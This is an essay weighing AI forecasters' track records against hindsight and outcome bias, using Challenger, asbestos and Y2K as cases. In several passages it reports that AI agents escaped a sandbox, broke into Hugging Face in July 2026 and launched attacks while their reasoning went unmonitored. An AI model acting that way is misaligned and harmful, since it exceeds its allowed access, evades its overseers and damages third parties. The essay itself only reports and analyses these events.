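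The AI 2027 scenario has done fairly well so far, but graders disagree on how well. In September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found progress about one month behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded it more harshly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

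The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged. Seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, so it averaged over categories to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

Bregman reports that the world is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and links to an update from the same group. The evidence he describes suggests only that Anthropic is roughly on schedule, which is still impressive for a scenario that critics dismissed as science fiction. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, so AI alone would make the work about 1.8 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

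### Dates that passed or moved

Other people who warn about AI have done worse. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted with "high confidence" that this would not happen, and he was right. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei had been too optimistic about how soon there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can.

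Eliezer Yudkowsky's earliest forecasts were badly wrong. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) reports that in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and human extinction as the default result. Two years later he thought his own small team would probably build a more-than-human AI around 2008 or 2010. These failures count against the claim that the people who warn about AI have always been right, but they are weak evidence against his present arguments because he has changed his mind about a great deal since then.

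Some people who warn about AI have underestimated how fast it would progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model that put the arrival of transformative AI at around 2050, and within two years she had moved her estimate to about 2040. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* attributes the error largely to the model's assumptions about how fast algorithms would improve.

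Kokotajlo's group lengthened its timelines during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Full coding automation here means the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, but it makes the forecaster's record harder to score, because someone who has named several dates can later point to whichever came closest.

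Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judges three of his eight main predictions to be on track and leaves four undecided. It judges one, that open-source models would fade, to be clearly wrong.

Very few people have predicted that AI would cause actual harm by a specific, near date. One forecaster expected an AI incident in 2025 that would cause billions of dollars in damage or kill hundreds of people, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades that as probably false. Together with Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology, this makes two misses, which is too few to establish a pattern.

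### The sceptics' record

Bregman's main example of a failed sceptic is Ed Zitron, a technology writer who also runs a public relations firm. Bregman says the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. In 2024 Zitron called generative AI a dead-end technology that had peaked. In 2025 he wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired for it, but a year later the app had passed 750 million.

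Luu says in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that he began his search for predictions with a Reddit post that made fun of Zitron. He suspected that its author might have picked the worst examples, so he asked ChatGPT for a list without telling it to favour hits or misses. He then read or skimmed the posts it linked to and dropped predictions that nobody could check or that were bound to come true. For example, he left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, since a company that loses money has almost no other options.

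Luu graded alone, is openly contemptuous of Zitron, and thinks his own post almost certainly contains several errors. He corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron was probably writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. But even if eight of the 25 predictions Luu marked wrong were actually right, Zitron would still have been right only about a third of the time.

Bregman jokes that Zitron did worse than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, borrowing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's comparison for pundits. This is a little unfair, because Zitron often predicted dramatic events, such as the decline of huge companies, and most dramatic predictions fail whoever makes them. It is fairer to criticize him for being so sure of them. Luu also found his reasoning poor. In November 2024, Zitron described Meta as a dying company, citing an outside estimate of Facebook's user numbers, but Meta's revenue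 grew by 22% both that year and the next.

Gary Marcus has been much more accurate. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt (2026) took 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT score them against the evidence as of March 2026. Among the claims that the models could check, more were right than wrong, and Marcus was most accurate about specific technical faults in AI systems.

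Nobody checked the models' verdicts by hand. In a discussion on the site frontpage, Goldblatt admitted that it is circular to have language models score claims about language models. One commenter there pointed out that Marcus's best-known theme, that the AI business is heading for a crash, is marked wrong in the dataset. Another doubted that he had ever said the crash would come by early 2026. The method treats each claim separately, so Marcus can earn many points for observing that chatbots make things up and lose only a few for the conclusions he draws from that observation.

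Marcus also grades his own predictions, and he considered all seven of his main ones for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", including that there would be a price war and that no model worthy of the name GPT-5 would appear. He allowed that o3, a model OpenAI had announced that December and trained to reason at length before answering, might be an exception. That exception turned out to matter more than the seven successes, because the same approach produced much of the progress of the next two years.

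On 5 November 2026, six days before Bregman's essay, Marcus wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". If he is right, he will deserve credit for a financial forecast, but a crash would not mean that AI can do less than people thought. The internet kept spreading after internet shares crashed in 2000.

### How the choice of forecaster decides the result

Bregman compares one of the best forecasters among those who warn about AI with one of the worst sceptics. A writer could get the opposite result by comparing Musk with Marcus, a sceptic, on whether AI would surpass people by the end of 2025. Both comparisons would be accurate, but neither would show much about the other people on each side.

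How accurate the same predictions seem also depends on when people judge them. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported in August 2025, just after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, that the backlash against AI was validating Marcus. Fifteen months later, Bregman thought events had validated Kokotajlo.

Bregman thinks the successful forecasters simply looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed the line would keep going up. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil has made predictions this way for decades, and Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, scored him at 7%. Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86% on the same predictions, so a score can depend more on the grader than on the forecaster. Kurzweil is an optimist who expected people to be living indefinitely by now, and few people cite him as proof that extending trends always works.

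Easy predictions can also improve a score. State of AI Report (2026), an investor's annual review, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 of its own past predictions. It points out that predicting "nothing unusual" every year would have scored well but given readers no information. We should therefore be more impressed by Kokotajlo's 19 hits, many of which were unusual, and less impressed by a sceptic who is right that AGI did not arrive in a particular year.

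A more serious problem is that Kokotajlo became famous partly because his essay came true. With enough people writing about the future of AI in 2021, somebody was likely to do well by luck. A fair comparison requires choosing the forecasters before anyone knows how they did.

### Larger samples

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

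Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which people often quoted as proof that AI experts know nothing about the future. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the people correctly, researchers who worked on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. That might be because they knew more, or because people who think general AI is close are keener to work on it.

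The finding about 15 to 25 years still holds after the correction, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone's date. But a long series of failed predictions does not show that the next one will fail, because someone who always says "in twenty years" will be right once after decades of being wrong.

The best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, including AI, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had them argue in teams for cash prizes, hoping their estimates would converge, but they didn't. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki.

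By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
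| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts, who were the more worried group, gave the four results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. That ratio of about 2.5 to 1 is a real but modest advantage for the experts. Multiplying each column would give a ratio of about 65 to 1, but that is less sensible because it assumes the results were independent. They were far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four.

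Across all their scored questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who know a field well may simply expect a lot from it, which would have made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

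The institute found no meaningful correlation between individuals' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This counts against Bregman, but not decisively, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI.

A simple rule that extended existing trends also beat the typical individual forecaster. Bregman attributes the success of those who warn about AI to this method, but someone can extend a trend correctly without knowing whether it will lead to extinction.

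A later survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, supports the same conclusion. Its forecasters were mostly junior and mostly expected human-level AI soon, and three-quarters of them gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, like human extinction. The AI Futures Project notes that the forecasters expected a top score of 88% on the SWE-bench Verified test by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

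### From capabilities to catastrophe

Bregman writes that "the crazy people have been right about AI capabilities", which is narrower than his headline claim. A catastrophe would also require misalignment, failed control and great harm. If a reader raises the chance that powerful AI will arrive from 50% to 100% because of Kokotajlo's record, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubles. A record on capabilities can't raise that estimate any further unless it also changes the reader's mind about the other steps.

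There is a good argument that people who underestimated AI's progress should take its risks more seriously. Many people thought catastrophe unlikely because they thought powerful AI was far away. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and in 2026 OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Anyone who doubted the risk because they expected slow progress now needs another reason to doubt it. Similarly, anyone who wrongly agreed with Arthur Samuel that a machine can do only what people have shown it how to do should listen more carefully to Norbert Wiener's warnings about control.

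Kokotajlo has also been right about a few things other than capabilities. In a 2021 essay, he predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which AIs could gain from treachery, and that people would then argue about the confusing results. Both happened in 2025. The Hugging Face break-in also fitted the warning in *AI 2027* about agents trained on long tasks. So the people who warn about AI have earned some trust on misalignment as well as capabilities.

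The argument against extrapolating from Kokotajlo's record is that his big misses in 2021 were about political groups, governments and factories. Whether people lose control of AI, and whether billions then die, depends heavily on how governments and companies react and on what machines can do in the physical world. If his forecasts are weakest on these subjects, his success with chatbots and agents is a poor reason to trust the last chapters of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo disputes part of this, and told Collier that people who say he overestimates how fast AI changes the physical world are generalising from chip factories alone, and that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. But people can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, and killing most of humanity would require far more than widespread use.

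Kokotajlo and Collier also disagreed about how sceptical to be of a future unlike anything in the past. Kokotajlo argued that economists who reject very fast growth because it has no precedent would have rejected the Industrial Revolution too. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that you would not live through such a change. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on whether there is specific evidence that this moment is different. The speed-up at Anthropic is such evidence for fast progress in AI, but it is much weaker evidence that people will fail to control the result.

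Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his record should make people believe him in general, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." That is more careful than Bregman was, and about right. Kokotajlo's forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve more weight than most people's, and his warnings about misalignment deserve a serious hearing, but his account of how people would lose control and die needs separate arguments to support it.

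There are also limits to what can be concluded from the sceptics' failures. Zitron argued that AI was useless and its makers were going broke, so showing that he was wrong removes one reason to feel safe but does not give a reason to expect extinction. The superforecasters, who were far less worried than the experts, earned their reputation on questions that can be settled fairly quickly. That reputation is no better a guide to whether 0.38% is the right figure for 2100 than Kokotajlo's is to what an AI might do in 2030.

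## Why does a disaster seem foreseeable once it has happened?

Few people who say after a disaster that the experts were right all along have checked what the experts said beforehand. They rely on their memory and on the warnings that journalists quote. Hindsight bias distorts their memory, making the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Journalists also look for people who predicted the disaster and rarely for people who predicted something else.

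Some disasters did have accurate warnings. Engineers objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and a British factory inspector reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Dated documents can show whether people foresaw a disaster or only believed afterward that they had.

### A war in Nepal and two presidential trips

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began research on hindsight bias with a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four endings had been. One group did not learn the ending. Each of the other groups read an extra sentence presenting one of the four endings as true.

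| Ending | Probability from students who did not know the ending | Probability from students who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British actually won, but students who believed a false ending also thought it more likely. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, students gave a higher probability to the ending they believed, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The rise was largest for the British victory, which popular accounts often use as an example.

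The students also judged the relevance of facts differently depending on who they thought had won. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Suppose someone who thinks every mixture equally likely draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. They should put the chance that the next ball is blue at 50%. If it is blue, the urn probably holds somewhat more blue balls than red, and they should raise their estimate of the chance of drawing blue to 4/7, or 57%. They would be mistaken to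 believe that they would have said 57% before the fifth draw.

To test for that mistake, Fischhoff asked a new set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Across four events, their estimates for the ending they had read were still 9.2 points too high on average. Others, asked to guess what students who did not know the ending had said, guessed 8.7 points too high. The war hardly showed the effect in the first of these tests, where the estimate for a British victory rose from 29.4% to 29.8%, which Fischhoff attributed to chance variation between samples. So the famous figures for the war show that knowing an ending changes how likely it seems, but not that people misjudge what they would have said without knowing it.

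None of these students had made a forecast that they could misremember, so Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people who had. In 1972, before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, they asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao in China. After each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their original estimates.

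For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% made the expected error of remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which is not clearly different from chance.

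Fischhoff and Beyth explain why misremembering a prediction makes it harder to learn from experience. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, it happens, and they later remember having said 50%. They may resolve to prepare for events they rate at 50%, which will leave them just as unprepared for the next event they rate at 30%.

### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three beliefs. "I said it would happen" is about a past forecast, which people can misremember. "It had to happen" means that the outcome was inevitable. "I knew it would happen" means that the person could have foreseen it.

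After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a man might remember telling his friends that something like this was coming. He can check his old messages to see whether he did. The messages can't show whether the break-in was inevitable, so if he believes it was, he needs to ask what else could have happened. If he thinks he saw it coming, he should ask how much he would have bet on it in June.

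People can believe both that an event was inevitable and that nobody could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs report that people who had some control over a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders, such as supporters of a losing team, tend to say they knew it would happen. A company and its critics may therefore disagree about whether an accident was foreseeable even when they agree on the facts. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) describe a proposal that seeing a bad outcome as inevitable may also make it easier to bear.

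An outcome seems most inevitable when people have a good explanation for it. Even a surprising outcome can produce strong hindsight bias if someone finds an explanation that removes the surprise. Robot stories might affect how people judge real events in this way, though nobody seems to have tested it. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* has an explanation ready when an AI agent escapes from its sandbox, and the escape may then seem inevitable.

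### How large is the effect?

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was smaller for real events than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities.

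Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had reached a similar figure in *The hindsight bias*, an earlier analysis of 122 studies. They reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. They called this small and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on the task.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was by Chen and colleagues (2021), who tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. They also tested 608 people in a repeat of a related 1977 experiment and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil,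 and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons.

Hindsight bias is probably real, since many studies have found it, but it is modest and seems to depend a good deal on the material and on how researchers ask the question. It can't explain a change from "this is ridiculous" to "this was obvious" in most people. A reader who changed their mind that much after the Hugging Face break-in probably also learned something from it.

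### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias affects how likely an event seems to have been. Outcome bias is judging a decision or forecast by how things turned out instead of by what people knew at the time. It can occur even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

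Only 20 students took part in that experiment, and each saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people who saw one ending each, and the gap between the ratings was larger. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Baron and Hershey had asked eight of the original students whether outcomes should affect such ratings, and seven said no. Most people in the replication seem to have thought outcomes should affect them, but the effect also appeared among those who disagreed.

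A patient's death could reveal something about the doctor, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the people judging a choice already knew everything relevant to it. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. People rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

People also judge forecasts by their outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, many people will say the forecaster was wrong, although about one in ten such events should happen. Outcome bias can also make a careless decision look fine. OpenAI's decision to run the July tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning would have been poor even if no agent had reached Hugging Face, but hardly anyone would have criticised it.

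### Lucky hits among many forecasters

Suppose 200 people each publish a detailed description of a future AI accident, and each has a 2% chance of being right by luck. On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 of them will be right. The chance that all 200 are wrong is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one person will seem to have foreseen the accident.

After the accident, a journalist finds the four writers and quotes them. Their essays are dated, and nobody has misremembered anything. The article will still mislead its readers, because four such essays were to be expected even if none of the 200 writers had any insight. *BAIT* (2026), a test of how well language models find biases in news writing, lists the selective citing of early warnings as a sign of hindsight bias. The 2026 articles that credited *R.U.R.* with foreseeing AI are open to this objection because they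 did not count the plays and novels whose predictions did not come true.

The remedy is to count everyone who made a prediction, including those whom nobody quoted later. A correct prediction is still some evidence that the person understood the subject. Suppose ten of the 200 understand it well and have a 50% chance of being right, while the other 190 still have a 2% chance. On average, the ten will produce 5 correct descriptions and the 190 will produce 3.8. Somebody who was right therefore has a 57% chance of being one of the ten (5 out of 8.8), compared with 5% for somebody picked at random from the 200.

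If all 200 then try to predict a second accident that is equally hard to foresee, the expected number who are right both times is about 2.5 among the ten and only 0.08 among the other 190. Someone who is right twice therefore has about a 97% chance of being one of the ten. This makes a series of dated forecasts like Daniel Kokotajlo's better evidence of insight than one spectacular success, although his forecasts were not independent of one another.

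### Did NASA ignore a clear warning about Challenger?

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had written to his managers on 31 July 1985 that a failure of the joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

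The night before the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued against it on a conference call with NASA. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight, and the forecast was for freezing weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

Baron and Hershey mention shuttle accidents as a case where it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision if we know only that the accident happened. After the Challenger accident, many people suspected something worse, that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find such misconduct when she began her research, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules.

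O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, beginning in 1981. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk, and further safe flights seemed to prove them right. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in it, so on the night before the launch they were arguing against their own earlier conclusions. Their case was weak by the standards of evidence that NASA normally used. They had little time and could not say at what temperature the seals would fail. The worst leak of gas past an O-ring had happened on the coldest flight, but another serious one had happened at 75°F.

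The Challenger engineers could have made a stronger case against launching with data they already had. Their charts focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and among those flights temperature seemed to make little difference. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden this pattern. Selective counting can also create a false pattern, as when people count only the forecasters who were right.

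Investigators who read the memos one after another, knowing that a disaster followed, see a series of warnings. NASA's managers had received the memos over several years, among reports of many other problems. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Roese and Vohs add that people often settle on the first explanation they think of, which tends to involve somebody's intentions. A story about ruthless managers is easier to grasp than one about a gradual change in what everyone considered normal, but it would not help well-meaning managers elsewhere who are making the same mistake.

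None of this makes Boisjoly's warning less accurate. Six months before the launch, he had named the part that would fail and the likely result, and on the night before it he and his colleagues warned about the cold. A lucky guess is unlikely to have been so specific. Outcome bias does not excuse the managers either. They asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe instead of asking for proof that it was safe, which would have been a mistake even if Challenger had landed safely.

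Another Thiokol engineer, Bob Ebeling, later recalled telling his wife the night before the launch that the shuttle would blow up. He may well have said it, but Fischhoff and Beyth found that people's memories of their own forecasts are unreliable. In a memo of October 1985, which begins "HELP!", Ebeling complained of delays to the work on the seals. The memo is much better evidence of what he thought before the accident.

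### What did people know about asbestos, and when?

Asbestos is a fireproof mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used in huge amounts as insulation. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, wrote in 1898 of the "evil effects" of its dust on workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged, glass-like particles. A 1930 government report by Edward Merewether and Charles Price found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers examined. Richard Doll confirmed a link with lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

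When workers sued, asbestos companies argued that nobody had known of the danger at the time. The documents show this was partly true at first but later false. In 1898 a factory owner could have learned that the dust damaged lungs, but nobody could have told him about mesothelioma, which usually appears decades after a person inhales the fibres. After 1930 no well-informed manufacturer could honestly call the dust harmless. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at a rival company that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

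Hindsight bias might lead us to blame a factory owner in 1898 for cancers that no doctor had yet connected with asbestos. But Simpson wrote his letter before most of the deaths, so we cannot dismiss it as hindsight. Merewether and Price reported on the healthy workers they examined as well as the sick ones, and researchers in several countries kept finding harm, so the warnings were not just lucky guesses among many forecasts.

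People can also be too quick to accuse others of hindsight bias. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, uses the bias to explain why an Italian court in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison over an earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but the prosecutors largely argued that the group had falsely reassured residents six days earlier. A court can examine that charge without assuming that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists but upheld the official's conviction with a shorter sentence.

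### Can people correct for hindsight?

Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it, but he thought having them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

Roese and Vohs recommend reducing hindsight bias by asking people to explain how things could have gone otherwise. In one experiment, doctors considered several possible diagnoses for a patient and then learned which was correct. Those who had to explain why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The method works best with two or three alternatives. People who have to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

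Guilbault and colleagues pooled studies of hindsight bias and found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. That average may combine useful methods with useless ones, such as simple warnings. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues found that training against cognitive biases in general has a small benefit of 0.26 standard deviations. An early meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but a later, larger one found no relation.

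The wording of the question may also matter. In an experiment described in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it a probability of 59% on average. When the researchers then asked for a judgement as if the outcome were still unknown, the average fell to 49%. So people may sometimes be able to set an outcome aside, but do so only when clearly asked.

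Anyone who now thinks the Hugging Face break-in was inevitable can try the method on it. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May might have warned the people who rebuilt the package store in July, who might then have closed the way out to the internet. Or Hugging Face's login details might not have been exposed, and the agents might have used up their time on the automatic scorer. Both versions are easy to believe. The warnings about AI agents would have been just as well founded in either, but far fewer people would have called them prophetic.

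There is little sign that writing a forecast down beforehand changes how foreseeable the outcome seems afterwards. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study, by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than those who had not. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. Even if writing a forecast down doesn't improve its author's memory of it, the record is useful because other people can read it.

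## Why does a warning seem foolish when nothing happens?

On 1 January 2000, almost every computer in the world kept working. Companies and governments had spent about $300 billion preparing for the year-2000 bug, and people soon began calling the danger a hoax. The lack of a disaster did not prove them right, because the spending may have prevented one.

People may also mistake a lucky escape for proof of safety, or stop listening after several false alarms. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would survive to report it. But some warnings are false, and a forecaster who was wrong can use any of these explanations as an excuse.

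### The year-2000 bug

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A program that worked out ages by subtraction could calculate in 2000 that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* explains that programmers could correct such software, but faulty hardware had to be replaced. Executive Magazine reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that the United States accounted for a third of the $300 billion.

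A few systems did fail. According to Silicon UK's *Tales In Tech History*, the most serious failure was perhaps at a nuclear facility in Ishikawa, Japan, where some radiation equipment stopped working but backups kept the public safe. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, arguably did more harm. It miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

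The best argument that much of the money spent on the Year 2000 bug was wasted is that places that spent little had few problems. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* cites Russia, China and small African nations. Critics say the same of schools and small businesses, according to Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem*. If the bug had been as dangerous as people had said, these places should have suffered badly.

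The Conversation replies that software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so other people's work protected those who had done nothing. Poorer countries also depended less on computers. IDC had made that point in advance, predicting that some of the least prepared countries "won't feel it at all" because the harm depends on how much a computer failure matters as well as how long it lasts. However, IDC also expected Russia and Korea to lose the most business revenue, and both got through with little trouble.

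The comparison between countries suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it does not show that the bug was harmless. Similarly, an unvaccinated child may stay healthy in a vaccinated school even though measles is dangerous. Successful prevention makes the danger look as if it never existed, which is called the preparedness paradox. A warning that leads people to prevent the disaster is a self-defeating prediction, and the person who gave it may look foolish because others acted on it.

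The paradox also helps anyone who sells protection against an imaginary danger, since they too can point out that nothing happened. Distinguishing real dangers from imaginary ones requires evidence of what happens without the precautions. Engineers could set an unrepaired computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether it failed. The nearest equivalent for AI is to run the same model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did this after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and its models were far less likely to launch attacks with ChatGPT's normal setup. If such attacks stay rare, that will be some evidence that precautions work, at least for this kind of misbehaviour.

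### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

In one experiment, people judged the manager of an uncrewed space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and more highly than the one whose mission failed. Rating the same decisions differently because of their results is called outcome bias.

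In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people whether to drive a rover on Mars in weather that might wreck it. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. The near misses lowered the felt risk, so people could become more willing to drive without miscalculating the odds.

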